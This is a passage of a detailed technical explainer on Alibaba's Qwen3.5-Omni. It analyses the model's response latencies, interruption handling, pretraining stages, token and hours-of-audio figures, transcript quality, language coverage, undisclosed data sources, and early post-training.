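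Alibaba hasn't adopted ARIA in all its speech systems. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, from July 2026, follows the recipe of CosyVoice 2 and its successor in the first training stage, and doesn't mention ARIA in its description of the method. It uses reinforcement learning to reward correct words and plausible progress through the text, and to discourage speech of abnormal length. Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker also went through reinforcement learning, which could have reduced skipped words and similar errors without ARIA.

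## Answering in real time

In a spoken conversation, people notice the silence after they finish talking more than any other delay. Developers measure it as first-packet latency, the time from the end of the user's input to the first playable piece of speech. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives a latency of 235 milliseconds for Flash and 435 for Plus, with one user sending only audio. To keep the delay short, the system does as much work as it can before the user stops talking.

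### From microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose the bicycle's owner calls the assistant live, points the phone at the back wheel and asks "what's wrong with it?" Alibaba Cloud's developer guide, *Qwen-Omni-Realtime Python SDK*, recommends sending sound in 100-millisecond packets and one or two pictures a second. The server collects them in a buffer. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Real-time multimodal interaction flow*, the server detects when the owner starts and stops speaking, then closes the buffer and turns its contents into a message for the model.

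The Qwen team uses chunked prefilling so that a long question doesn't cause a long wait. Prefilling is the processing of the input before the model produces its first output token. The Thinker can process each chunk as it arrives, because what it stores about the early part of a question doesn't depend on what comes later. When the owner stops talking, only the last chunk is left to process.

The Talker also has to prefill, because it receives the Thinker's representations of sound and pictures. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the Talker starts prefilling a chunk's representations as soon as the Thinker finishes that chunk, while the Thinker processes the next one.

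Suppose a recording has four chunks, and each takes the Thinker 40 milliseconds and the Talker 20. If the Talker starts only after the Thinker has processed all four, they need 4 × 40 + 4 × 20 = 240 milliseconds. With the overlap, the Talker finishes the first three chunks while the Thinker is still processing the fourth, so they need 4 × 40 + 20 = 180 milliseconds. In a live conversation, both have processed the first three chunks before the user stops speaking, so only the fourth remains, which takes 40 + 20 = 60 milliseconds.

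Qwen3.5-Omni keeps chunked prefilling, which the team says shortens the wait for both networks. The newer report doesn't describe the overlap again, and Alibaba Cloud doesn't specify how much the hosted service reads before it closes the buffer.

After the end of the question, the team lists these times for Plus with one user and audio input:

1. The Thinker produces its first text token after 162 milliseconds.
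2. The Talker takes 54 milliseconds to produce its first chunk of speech.
3. The waveform decoder takes 3 to 5 milliseconds to turn codes into sound.

These steps add up to about 220 milliseconds, only half of the 435 that the team gives for the whole process.

### The published latencies

The table gives first-packet latency in milliseconds, with audio input before the slash and video input after it. The team tested Qwen3-Omni with up to six simultaneous users and the newer models with up to eight.

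| Simultaneous users | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 / 547 | 235 / 426 | 435 / 651 |
| 4 | 728 / 1,517 | 298 / 891 | 619 / 1,515 |
| 6 | 1,172 / 2,284 | not given | not given |
| 8 | not given | 352 / 1,625 | 955 / 1,980 |

For a single user with audio input, Flash is no faster than Qwen3-Omni, but it is faster when several people use the server at once. Even Plus, a much larger model, starts speaking sooner with eight users than Qwen3-Omni does with six.

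Most of the difference with audio comes from the Thinker. In Qwen3-Omni, the Thinker took 88 milliseconds to produce its first text token with one user and 673 with six, although the team wrote that such waits stay "largely unaffected under high concurrency". In Flash, it takes 80 milliseconds with one user and only 103 with eight. The lower audio token rate and the hybrid attention layers may both help, but better scheduling or more hardware would too, and the team doesn't separate these causes.

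The team also describes Qwen3.5-Omni's latency as stable under load, which is fair for Flash with audio. But going from one user to eight more than doubles the latency of Plus and nearly quadruples that of Flash with video.

### Time outside the listed steps

In Flash, with one user and audio input, the Thinker and Talker waits add up to 136 milliseconds, and the total is 235. The team explains that the rows of its table don't simply add up to the total because ARIA puts text and speech into one sequence. The total is instead the time taken by the critical path, the chain of steps that must finish before the first sound can play.

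This explanation is incomplete because the total is 99 milliseconds longer than the sum of the steps. Overlapping steps would make it shorter, so something else must happen on the critical path.

Part of it could come from preparing the last piece of input, which includes running the encoders. For Qwen3-Omni, the team listed this step separately, at 72 milliseconds for audio, and the rows did add up (72 + 88 + 57 + 14 + 3 = 234). The newer table has no such row, but the team now starts the Thinker's clock when the input arrives, so the Thinker's figure may already include this step.

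The Talker may also wait for more than one text token before it starts, as ARIA allows. With audio input, Flash's unexplained time is 17.5 to 17.7 times the Thinker's time per text token, whether there are one, four or eight users. A ratio like this would result if the Talker waited for 17 or 18 more tokens. But the ratio varies from about 13 to 18 in Plus and reaches 47 in Flash with video, so the match may be a coincidence.

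### Why video slows down most under load

With video input, the wait for Flash's first text token triples from 255 to 765 milliseconds as the number of users rises from one to eight. The team doesn't explain the increase, but it likely comes from the difference between reading input and writing output.

When generating text, the Thinker processes one token per user at each step. Much of the time is spent fetching parameters from memory, which the server can do once for several users. With audio input, Flash therefore produces 177 text tokens a second for one user and 942 in total for eight, while each user's time per token rises only from 5.6 to 9.6 milliseconds.

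Video involves far more tokens at once than audio. A second of sound adds about six tokens, while a single 720p picture needs about 900. One user's pictures can already keep the processors busy, so eight users' pictures have to compete for them. The team doesn't give the length or resolution of its test videos, so the effect can't be calculated.

The latency breakdown for Qwen3-Omni supports this explanation. As the number of users with video rose from one to six, the preparation step, which includes the encoders, grew only from 160 to 200 milliseconds, while the Thinker's delay grew from 160 to 1,330 milliseconds. The bottleneck was therefore the Thinker, not the vision encoder.

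Flash's total latency with video rises by 1,199 milliseconds when the number of users goes from one to eight. A longer wait for the Thinker's first token accounts for 510 milliseconds of the increase, and a longer wait for the Talker's first chunk accounts for 55. The remaining 634 milliseconds, more than half of the increase, are unexplained.

### Generating speech faster than it plays

After the first sound, the system has to produce each new piece of speech before the previous one finishes playing. The real-time factor is the time needed to generate speech divided by the length of that speech, so any value below 1 is fast enough in principle. The team reports 0.178 for Flash with one user, which means a second of speech takes 0.178 seconds to generate. The highest value in its table is 0.334, for Plus with eight users.

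These figures also imply the length of a codec frame, which the team doesn't state for Qwen3.5-Omni. In Flash, the Talker and the MTP module take 14.2 milliseconds per frame, and dividing that by the real-time factor of 0.178 gives a frame of 80 milliseconds. The same calculation for the other five audio settings gives between 77 and 80. The output therefore appears to remain at 12.5 frames a second, as in Qwen3-Omni, even though the team halved the rate of the input audio tokens. This is an inference from rounded numbers, but a 160-millisecond frame would give Flash a real-time factor of only 0.089.

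The new figure is far below Qwen3-Omni's real-time factor of 0.47, but the team calculated the two differently. The old figure adds the times for one Thinker token, one Talker token, the MTP module and the decoder, then divides by 80. The new one evidently counts only the Talker and the MTP module. By the old method, Flash would be at about 0.3 and Plus at about 0.45, so Plus is roughly level with Qwen3-Omni.

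### How long a caller waits

The team calls all these latencies theoretical. It measured them on an internal version of vLLM and doesn't name the hardware. Timing starts when the server has the input, so the figures exclude network delay.

Serving software alone can change such figures severalfold. On three GPUs with 64 simultaneous requests, vLLM reduced Qwen3-Omni's average wait for the first sound from 5,884 milliseconds to 632 without changing the model. One improvement cut the wait to 2,790 milliseconds by letting the GPUs replay a recorded series of operations instead of waiting for the main processor to launch each one. Another cut it to 655 milliseconds by passing on partial results, so that the Talker could start before the Thinker finished its answer and the decoder could start before the Talker finished its codes.

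Artificial Analysis, an outside firm that tests AI models, reports in *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus* that the hosted Plus version takes 2.87 seconds to produce the first token of a text answer through Alibaba's API. The median for comparable models is 1.76 seconds. This test doesn't measure speech, so it can't be used to check the 435-millisecond figure.

*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports Alibaba's timings of the successor's live service, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, measured from the customer's side. The service returned its first sound after 0.98 to 1.03 seconds with audio input and 1.21 to 1.35 seconds with video, including time spent on the network and Alibaba's servers. It then generated speech about 6.5 times as fast as it plays. Qwen3.5-Omni is a different model, but its callers could plausibly also wait much longer than the theoretical figures suggest.

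Customers can check this themselves by running the sample code in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime*, the launch-time guide to the live service. The code prints the delay before the first text and the first sound of each answer. A careful test would also record what comes out of the loudspeaker, because software can underreport the delay. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compared three voice systems and found that the latencies reported by the software frameworks left out most of the time spent on transport.

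None of the model's published latencies includes the time needed to detect that the user has finished speaking. By default, the live service waits for 800 milliseconds of silence before it responds. If the 435-millisecond latency for Plus is measured from the end of that wait, the user hears nothing for at least 1.2 seconds, and the deliberate wait accounts for almost two thirds of that time. The successor's latencies also exclude this wait, because the team turned off automatic detection and marked where the input ended.

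Developers can set the silence from 0.2 to 6 seconds. A short setting makes answers faster, but the assistant may start talking when the owner pauses after "what's wrong with..." to look for the right word. Developers can also avoid the wait with a push-to-talk button, which marks the end of the question.

### Telling an interruption from a noise

The microphone also picks up sounds while the assistant is speaking. Suppose the assistant has just said "One link of the chain" when a lorry passes, the owner murmurs "mm-hm", or the owner says "no, I mean the brake." The assistant should keep talking in the first two cases and stop in the third, but a detector that reacts only to sound may stop it every time. Alibaba Cloud recommends headphones in one of its examples because the microphone can pick up the assistant's own voice and trigger an interruption.

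Qwen3.5-Omni uses semantic interruption, which judges whether a sound is an attempt to speak to the assistant. The technical report describes it in one phrase, "native turn-taking intent recognition", and Alibaba Cloud adds only that it prevents filler sounds and meaningless background noise from interrupting the assistant.

The word "native" suggests that Qwen3.5-Omni makes this judgement itself, but the team doesn't say which part is responsible. It could be the Thinker or a smaller network that uses the same audio tokens. The description also omits the error rate, the added delay, and whether the model uses the camera, which could show whether the owner is facing the phone or talking to someone else.

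The API settings add to the uncertainty. The current developer guide describes two detectors. The default, server_vad, uses only acoustic features, while semantic_vad checks whether speech is meaningful and can ignore filler words. The launch-time guide advertised semantic interruption, but its sample settings listed server_vad as the required detector. Either semantic interruption worked separately from this setting at first, or customers couldn't yet select it.

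OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* also describes a setting with the same name as Alibaba's, in which a model uses the words spoken so far to estimate whether the user has finished speaking.

### Listening while speaking

Whichever detector a developer chooses, the live service takes turns with the user. A customer's program can keep sending sound and pictures during an answer. According to Alibaba Cloud, new speech from the user stops the answer and returns the service to listening. Otherwise, the service finishes the answer and then waits for the next question.

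Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time. Moshi, an early example from the French laboratory Kyutai, is an open model that processes the user's voice and its own as parallel streams. Such a model can, in principle, say "mm-hm" during a long explanation or change its answer when the user objects. But it has to decide continuously whether to speak, which gives it more chances to get the timing wrong.

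*IndicFDB* (2026) tested Moshi, two other open full-duplex models and four commercial services on conversations in Indian languages, for a total of 35 combinations of model and language. The combinations that answered in less than a second on average all spoke during at least 10% of the user's pauses, and all but one spoke during at least 25%. Those that spoke during less than 1% of pauses took at least 1.125 seconds to answer. The study didn't include Qwen3.5-Omni, but the default 800-millisecond silence plus the theoretical latency of Plus would put it among the slower systems, which interrupted users less.

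The difficulty also appears in a model from the same family. *D2* (2026) describes a method that turns Qwen3-Omni into a full-duplex model working in 80-millisecond slices. The converted model answered 99.2% of finished questions, after 0.52 seconds on average, but stayed silent through only 21.3% of mid-sentence pauses. LLaMA-Omni 2, converted with the same method, stayed silent through 74.5% of these pauses, with a response delay of 0.75 seconds, so the method alone doesn't explain Qwen3-Omni's low score.

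Some full-duplex models have the opposite problem and sometimes fail to reply when the user has finished speaking. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that its open model replies in only 81.5% of these cases, after 448 milliseconds.

Alibaba has since given the timing decision to a separate network in another voice system. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes one model that writes the answer and a second that decides whether to listen, speak, stop or resume. The second model bases its decision on the incoming sound, the conversation history and whether the assistant is already speaking. It can also follow an instruction such as "wait until I say I'm done". In one test, the new system responded to 13% of background speech, compared with 73% for the previous version.

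## Pretraining and the 100 million hours of data

In pretraining, the first and usually largest part of training, a model predicts the next token across a huge amount of material. After each batch, the software adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. The Thinker can only write text, so it probably learns only from its predictions of text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes this method for models that take in images and text. If the Thinker is trained this way, it can learn from a recording of a clicking bicycle chain only when the recording comes with words, such as a transcript or a description. In the Qwen team's list of training material, nearly every kind of sound and picture comes with text.

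### Three stages

The team built Qwen3.5-Omni from parts that it had already trained: a Qwen3.5 language model, the Qwen3.5 vision encoder and AuT. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes three stages of pretraining:

| Stage | What the team trained | Longest sequence | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alignment | adapters, then encoders | not given | not given |
| General | all parameters | 32,768 tokens | about 4 trillion tokens |
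| Long context | not stated, probably all parameters | 262,144 tokens | not given |

In the first stage, the team kept the language model frozen, so its parameters didn't change. Suppose a training example pairs a recording of someone saying "the chain is stiff" with a transcript. The encoder and its adapter turn the sound into tokens, and the language model predicts the transcript from them. The software traces each error back through the frozen language model and adjusts the adapter to reduce it. Once the adapter works, the software adjusts the encoder as well. Adjusting the encoder earlier could make it worse, because the language model can't yet interpret the adapter's output.

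The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives another reason for this order. In earlier models, the team trained each encoder together with its adapter while the language model stayed frozen. The team came to suspect that the encoder was learning to compensate for the language model's limitations, and that this made it worse at perception.

The vision encoder had already worked with a Qwen3.5 language model, so it probably needed little alignment. AuT had worked only with its own decoder, so most of the alignment in this stage was probably for audio.

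In the second stage, the team trained all the parameters together on text, sound, images and video, and varied the wording of each task's instructions to help the model follow requests phrased in different ways. The limit was 32,768 tokens, which holds about 87 minutes of sound, or 72 seconds of 720p video with sound at one frame a second. In the same stage of Qwen3-Omni's training, the limit was 8,192 tokens, which held 11 minutes of sound at that model's higher token rate.

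The third stage extended the sequences to 262,144 tokens, enough for 11 hours and 39 minutes of sound, and included a larger share of long recordings and videos. Qwen3-Omni's training had ended with sequences of 32,768 tokens, or about 44 minutes of sound, enough to cover the 40-minute recordings it accepts. The ten hours claimed for Qwen3.5-Omni also fit within its training sequences, but the team doesn't say how many recordings came close to that length. Developers often fill a long sequence with several shorter items, and a model trained mostly on those would see few examples that connect the start of a long recording with its end. The team reports significant improvements on long inputs from this stage but publishes no scores from before and after it.

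### What "natively pretrained" can mean

Qwen3.5-Omni started with a pretrained language model, vision encoder and audio encoder. The team calls it "natively pretrained in an omnimodal manner", but it doesn't meet the strictest definition of "native". *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini et al., 2025) uses the term only for models trained from scratch on all media at once, without a pretrained language model or vision encoder.

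Alibaba called Qwen3.5 "natively multimodal" when it released the model, and the Qwen3.5-4B model card describes the family's training as "early fusion", meaning that text and pictures were mixed from an early point. The language model could therefore already interpret pictures when the Omni team began to add sound.

"Native" could also mean only that all the parameters eventually learn from all the media. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a simpler design, in which a small adapter connects an encoder to a frozen language model. This makes training easy but limits how well the model can combine different media. Qwen3.5-Omni's first stage resembles this design, but in the second stage the language model itself learns from about two trillion tokens of sound.

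Starting from a trained language model doesn't necessarily give a multimodal model a lasting advantage. Shukor and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on images and text with models that started from a one-billion-parameter language model already trained on more than two trillion tokens of text. The models trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but needed up to a trillion on plain text and on documents that mix text and images. The researchers conclude that training from scratch could be more efficient overall. But a company that already has a suitable language model would have to train a new one on up to a trillion tokens just to catch up.

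When a new medium enters training can also matter. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained models with up to 3.5 billion parameters, keeping the total amount of data constant and varying when images were added. Adding images from the first step protected performance on text, while adding them late and in high concentration made the models better at predicting image captions.

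This advantage of late addition shrank with the square root of the model's size, so a model with 100 times as many parameters would have only a tenth of it. The harm to text performance stayed about the same at every size. The better caption predictions also didn't lead to better scores on vision benchmarks, so Liew and colleagues recommend early mixing for large models.

They also found that a token of plain text was worth only about 1.3% of a caption token for learning captions. If the same were true of sound, the Thinker's long training on text would barely help it recognise a clicking chain, and it would have to learn such sounds from audio. Text should help much more with transcripts, which are ordinary sentences.

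*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, also favours early mixing. Models that received pictures late tended to rely on what they had already learned from language, which the researchers call "vision laziness". A Thinker with the same tendency for sound might tell the bicycle's owner that the chain is clicking, based on how often chains click rather than on the recording. Nobody has tested Qwen3.5-Omni for this, but outsiders could test it through the API by replacing the soundtrack with a different noise.

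The two studies of timing cover only images and text. The closest evidence on sound comes from the Qwen team's own experiment with Qwen3-Omni. The team compared three models of the same size: one for text, one for vision, and an Omni model that received the same text and vision data plus sound and video with sound. The Omni model scored higher than the text model on seven of 13 text benchmarks, lower on five and the same on one. It beat the vision model on nine of 12 image and video benchmarks. Most differences were small, but some were not:

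| Benchmark | What it tests | Text or vision model | Omni model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | general knowledge | 81.24 | 81.69 |
| EvalPlus | programming | 69.70 | 73.96 |
| MMMU | college-level problems with images | 57.22 | 59.33 |
| RealWorldQA | questions about everyday scenes | 73.98 | 71.89 |
| MVBench | short videos | 71.87 | 69.50 |
| LVBench | long videos | 48.61 | 51.07 |

These results support the team's claim that adding sound doesn't harm text skills overall. The team found no measurable gain in language ability from adding sound or pictures. It credits early mixing for the lack of harm, but the experiment didn't include a version with sound added late, so it can't show whether the timing mattered.

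The amount of text in the mix may matter more. In Liew and colleagues' experiments, text skills collapsed when the later training contained image captions and no other text. Their formula for the damage to text performance held only when images and captions made up at most 82% of the tokens. In the second stage of Qwen3.5-Omni's training, material other than plain text makes up 79% of the tokens. That share is within the formula's range, but the material is largely sound, which the formula doesn't cover.

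Specialised experts could also reduce the competition between media. Shukor and colleagues found that some experts in a small mixture-of-experts model came to specialise in text and others in images, most clearly in the first and last layers. Their learned router also worked better than a fixed rule that sent all text to one sub-network and all images to another.

### The mix of tokens

The table compares the team's figures for the size of each category in the second stage with those for the same stage of Qwen3-Omni's training, in trillions of tokens.

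| Category | Qwen3-Omni | Share | Qwen3.5-Omni | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.57 | 25% | 0.92 | 21% |
| Audio | 0.77 | 34% | 1.99 | 46% |
| Image | 0.82 | 36% | 0.95 | 22% |
| Video | 0.05 | 2% | 0.14 | 3% |
| Video with audio | 0.05 | 2% | 0.29 | 7% |
| Total | 2.26 | | 4.29 | |

The total for Qwen3.5-Omni is 4.29 trillion, although the team writes "approximately 4 trillion". It may have rounded the number, as it did with Qwen3-Omni's 2.26 trillion. But the first four categories add up to 4.00 trillion, so the team may instead have left out video with audio, or counted some of that material twice.

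Audio data grew the most in absolute terms, by 1.22 trillion tokens, or 60% of the total increase. Video with audio grew nearly sixfold from a very small base. Image data hardly grew, perhaps because Qwen3.5 had already learned from images.

From Qwen3-Omni to Qwen3.5-Omni, the audio data grew about fivefold in hours but only 2.6-fold in tokens, because each token now covers twice as much sound. Qwen3-Omni's 0.77 trillion audio tokens, at 12.5 tokens per second, correspond to about 17 million hours. Qwen3.5-Omni's 1.99 trillion, at 6.25 tokens per second, correspond to about 88 million hours.

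### From tokens to hours

The team says it trained Qwen3.5-Omni on more than 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) of "audio-visual" data. The token counts suggest that this data is something other than the video with sound that the phrase implies.

At 6.25 tokens a second, 100 million hours of sound take

100,000,000 × 3,600 × 6.25 = 2.25 trillion tokens

The audio category contains 1.99 trillion tokens, or 88 million hours. If all 0.29 trillion tokens in the category of video with audio represented sound, they would add another 13 million hours, bringing the total to 101 million, very close to the advertised figure. But some of those video tokens must represent images, so the two categories together should contain fewer hours of audio than that.

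The number of hours of video must be much smaller. Under the API's billing rules, an hour of 720p video with sound takes about 179,000 tokens, of which only 22,500 are for the sound. If the training videos had the same proportions, 0.29 trillion tokens would hold about 1.6 million hours. The silent videos would add about 0.9 million hours.

At this density, 100 million hours of video would take 17.9 trillion tokens, more than four times the size of the entire second stage. Using fewer or smaller frames would not reduce the total enough, because the two video categories together have only 4,300 tokens for each of the 100 million hours, less than a fifth of what the sound alone requires. Most of the "audio-visual" data therefore seems to be sound without pictures.

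The estimate of 88 million hours depends on three assumptions, and each could be wrong:

- The team used each recording once. If it used every recording twice, the audio category would contain only 44 million hours of different sound.
- The 100 million hours refer to the second stage. The first and third stages also contained sound, but the team doesn't say how much.
- The audio category counts only sound tokens, without the transcripts that belong to them.

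The third assumption is the most doubtful. Cui and colleagues give a figure of three to four text tokens per second of speech, so full transcripts of 88 million hours would take 1.0 to 1.3 trillion tokens. The text category has only 0.92 trillion, and that includes ordinary text. Qwen3.5-Omni's larger vocabulary probably shortens the transcripts somewhat, and many recordings may contain music or have only a short description. Still, the team may well have counted the transcripts as part of the audio category.

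In that case, each second of speech would account for about 9 to 10 tokens instead of 6.25, and the audio category would hold 54 to 60 million hours. The other 40 million or so hours would have to come from elsewhere, such as the other two stages or the separate training of AuT. Even then, audio-only recordings would make up most of the data.

### The 40 million hours behind AuT

The team doesn't say whether the 100 million hours include the 40 million hours of audio used to train AuT or the more than 20 million hours of speech used to train the Talker. Adding the three figures could therefore count many recordings more than once.

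Alibaba has used audio on a similar scale for other models. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes the speech recogniser that produced the transcripts for AuT, and the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer one.

| Training run | Hours of audio | Known contents |
|---|---|---|
| AuT for Qwen3-Omni | 20 million | 80% Chinese and English speech, 10% other languages, 10% audio understanding |
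| AuT for Qwen3-ASR | about 40 million | speech with machine-made transcripts, mostly Chinese and English |
| AuT for Qwen3.5-Omni | 40 million | 35% Chinese, 35% English, 30% other languages |
| Main pretraining of Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR | about 20 million | mostly transcribed speech and sequences that alternate text and audio |
| Qwen3.5-Omni as a whole | more than 100 million | not given |

The team gives the split for Qwen3.5-Omni's AuT as 3.5 : 3.5 : 3, or 14 million hours each of Chinese and English and 12 million hours of other languages. Qwen3-Omni's AuT had only about two million hours of other languages. The 12 million hours cover more than 20 languages, an average of less than 600,000 hours each, though the actual amounts probably vary widely.

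Transcribing 40 million hours of speech by hand would take 10,000 people four years if each transcribed 1,000 hours a year. According to its developers, the smaller version of Qwen3-ASR transcribes 2,000 seconds of speech per second when it handles 128 recordings at once on a single processor. At that speed, 1,000 processors could transcribe the 40 million hours in about 20 hours. The larger version would take about 33 hours. The Omni team doesn't say which version it used.

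### How machine-made transcripts pass on errors

AuT's decoder learns to predict its training transcripts even when they are wrong. The effect of an error depends on how regular the error is.

Suppose Qwen3-ASR transcribes the word "derailleur" correctly 90% of the time and otherwise writes various wrong words. AuT learns that "derailleur" is by far the most probable transcript, so it can avoid most of its teacher's mistakes. Now suppose that for speakers with one regional accent, Qwen3-ASR writes "change" for "chain" 70% of the time. AuT learns that "change" is the most probable transcript for that sound, and more recordings with the same mistake strengthen that prediction.

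The Qwen team found that a model can outperform its teacher in a related task, forced alignment. The team trained a new aligner on timestamps from an older one, the Montreal Forced Aligner, and acknowledged that these timestamps contain both noise and systematic shifts. On recordings timestamped by people, the new aligner's average error was 67–77% lower than that of other alignment methods. The team says that the new aligner smooths the timestamps instead of copying them. Smoothing works well for scattered errors, but a consistent shift in one direction is harder to remove.

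Qwen3.5-Omni uses AuT's encoder but not its decoder, so it doesn't directly inherit the tendency to write "change". However, the encoder was trained with little pressure to distinguish "chain" from "change" in that accent. Later training can correct this if it includes better transcripts. If the transcripts for the Thinker's pretraining came from the same recogniser, they would reinforce the mistake.

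Qwen3-ASR's own encoder was trained on about 40 million hours of audio with transcripts written by a program that its developers don't name. AuT in Qwen3.5-Omni therefore learned from a model that had itself learned from another program's transcripts, and a consistent mistake in those transcripts could be passed on to AuT.

A speech recogniser also leaves out most of what isn't speech. When Qwen3-ASR detects no speech in a recording, it returns an empty transcript, so a recording of only a bicycle chain clicking gets no label. Qwen3-Omni's AuT also trained on two million hours of audio-understanding data, which can include labels for such sounds. The new split is divided entirely among Chinese, English and other languages, with no separate category for this data. The team may have dropped it or counted it under the languages. If the team dropped it, the encoder would have had to learn about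 sounds such as engines and birdsong mostly during the Thinker's pretraining.

Developers can find some wrong transcripts by comparing the output of two speech recognisers. For Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, Alibaba used three recognisers to label the encoder's training data. In a later stage with about one million hours of audio, it transcribed the recordings again with VibeVoice, another recogniser, and removed those where the word error rate between the two transcripts was above 30%, or more than three differences per ten words.

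This check misses mistakes that both recognisers make. It can also remove correct transcripts of difficult speech, such as a rare dialect that the second recogniser handles badly, which makes the data less varied. The Qwen3.5-Omni team doesn't mention a similar check for AuT or for the Thinker's pretraining.

### Languages

Qwen3.5-Omni supports 201 languages for text and 113 languages and dialects for speech input. The technical report lists the 113 as 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects, while Alibaba Cloud's launch-time guide lists them as 92 languages and 21 dialects.

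The guide's list of 73 languages and 39 dialects doesn't match its own count. The list is almost the same as the technical report's, but the report includes Lingala and Cantonese as languages, while the guide includes Gujarati and treats Cantonese only as a dialect. The report's omission of Gujarati looks like an oversight, because the team's translation tests include it. The figures of 92 and 21 probably come from an older way of dividing the same 113 varieties.

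The number of distinct languages and dialects is somewhat lower than 113. The report lists Cantonese once as a language and twice among the dialects, for Guangdong and Hong Kong. It also lists some provinces separately from their capitals, such as Henan and Zhengzhou, or Hubei and Wuhan. The recordings may differ in accent, but the count depends heavily on which varieties the team treats as separate.

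Qwen3-ASR supports only 30 languages, all among the 74, so its transcripts are unlikely to be a reliable source for the other 44, which include Ukrainian, Bengali, Swahili and Icelandic. The model probably learned those from other transcripts during the Thinker's pretraining. Two of the 44, Esperanto and Interlingua, are constructed languages with few or no native speakers. Recordings of them are scarce outside volunteer projects, which suggests that at least some of the training data came from public collections.

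The team doesn't publish the number of hours for each language. Its main multilingual recognition result is an average over 60 languages, which can hide poor results in some of them. The average also leaves out several languages on the list, including Maori, Maltese and Mongolian. For Maori, the technical report provides no evidence beyond listing the language in a table.

### Where the data came from

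The technical report describes the data by medium, language and amount. It doesn't name any source for the pretraining data or say how much came from websites, broadcasters, purchased collections or Alibaba's own services. It also doesn't explain how the team obtained 100 million hours of recordings.

The paper also doesn't mention licences or consent. These matter more for recordings than for many other kinds of data, because a voice can identify a person and a private conversation can reveal a lot about them. Being free to listen to a podcast doesn't necessarily mean having permission to train a model on it. Without a list of sources, podcasters and broadcasters can't practically find out whether their recordings are in the collection.

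The team says almost nothing about filtering the Thinker's pretraining data, and doesn't say whether it removed duplicates, private information, harmful material or speech produced by other AI models. Popular songs and programmes appear online in many copies, so if many duplicates remained, the data would be much less varied than 100 million hours of distinct recordings.

The team also doesn't describe any search for overlap between the training data and the tests. A model that has already heard a test recording with its transcript may score well by remembering it. The LibriSpeech recordings, for example, are passages from audiobooks that anyone can download. Removing the LibriSpeech test files from the training data wouldn't be enough, because the complete audiobooks contain the same passages.

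Customers could look for signs of overlap without seeing the training data by recording new passages of the same kind after the model's release, sending both old and new recordings through the API, and comparing the word error rates. If the speakers, texts and sound quality were similar, a much lower rate on the old recordings would suggest that the model was trained on them.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including companies based elsewhere, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. At launch, Alibaba Cloud served Qwen3.5-Omni from Singapore and Beijing, but server location doesn't determine whether a company offers a model in the EU. The technical report neither contains such a summary nor refers to one. The law requires a general overview rather than a list of every recording, so a podcaster might not be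 able to tell even from a complete summary whether a particular episode was included.

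## Training after pretraining

Pretraining teaches the Thinker to predict the next token of almost any document. After pretraining alone, if someone asks it why a bicycle chain slips, it may continue with more questions, as in a list of frequently asked questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers. A rule, a person or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

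### Several teachers, one student

The Thinker's post-training has three stages. In the first, the Qwen team trained separate teacher models for text, vision and audio. The text tasks included reasoning, coding and agent work, in which a model uses tools such as web search over several steps. Each teacher went through its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then generated examples in its field. The team then trained a single student on all these examples, a process called distillation.

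With separate teachers, the team can train a coding model intensively to write programs that pass their tests, without having to preserve its ability to understand audio. However, the student also learns the teachers' mistakes, and there may be no single teacher that covers a task combining several fields, such as writing code from spoken instructions.

According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, all the teachers started from the pretrained base version of Qwen3.5. That model takes in text and images but not sound, so the audio teacher probably started from a version with an audio encoder. The report doesn't give the number of teachers or examples, or the share of examples from each field.

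### The same question, typed and spoken

After this stage, the model still answered spoken questions much worse than typed ones, especially in conversation. The team publishes no scores for this gap, but outside researchers had measured a similar one in Qwen3-Omni. In *X-OPD*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave that model the same questions in spoken and typed form and compared it with the text-only Qwen3 model of the same size. The table gives the scores in per cent.

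| Test | Text-only Qwen3, typed | Qwen3-Omni, typed | Qwen3-Omni, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG Bench Audio (logic) | 97.7 | 92.1 | 85.7 |
| Audio Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 29.3 | 26.1 | 23.6 |
| VoiceBench (knowledge, instructions, safety) | 91.0 | 91.0 | 89.2 |

Qwen3-Omni made nearly twice as many mistakes on the logic questions when they were spoken as when they were typed. It also did worse than the text-only model on typed questions, so spoken input explains only part of its lower accuracy.

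*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reviews several proposed causes of the modality gap. One is that speech takes more tokens than text, with less meaning in each. A second of speech corresponds to three or four text tokens. At that rate, Qwen3-Omni used three to four times as many tokens for a spoken question as for a typed one, while Qwen3.5-Omni uses only about twice as many. The team still found a substantial gap in Qwen3.5-Omni, so the extra tokens are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

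The second stage of post-training addresses the gap in quality between the model's answers to typed and spoken questions. Suppose someone asks, "My chain skips when I pedal hard. Do I need a new chain or new gears?" If they type it, the model might answer, "Measure the chain first. If it's worn, replace it. If the new chain still skips, replace the rear sprockets too." If they ask aloud, it might only say, "It could be either, so you should take it to a shop."

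The team used the answer to the typed question as the target for the spoken question. At each step, the model receives the recording and the first part of that answer, and training raises the probability of the next word. For example, given the recording and the words "Measure the", the model learns to continue with "chain".

### What "on-policy" usually means

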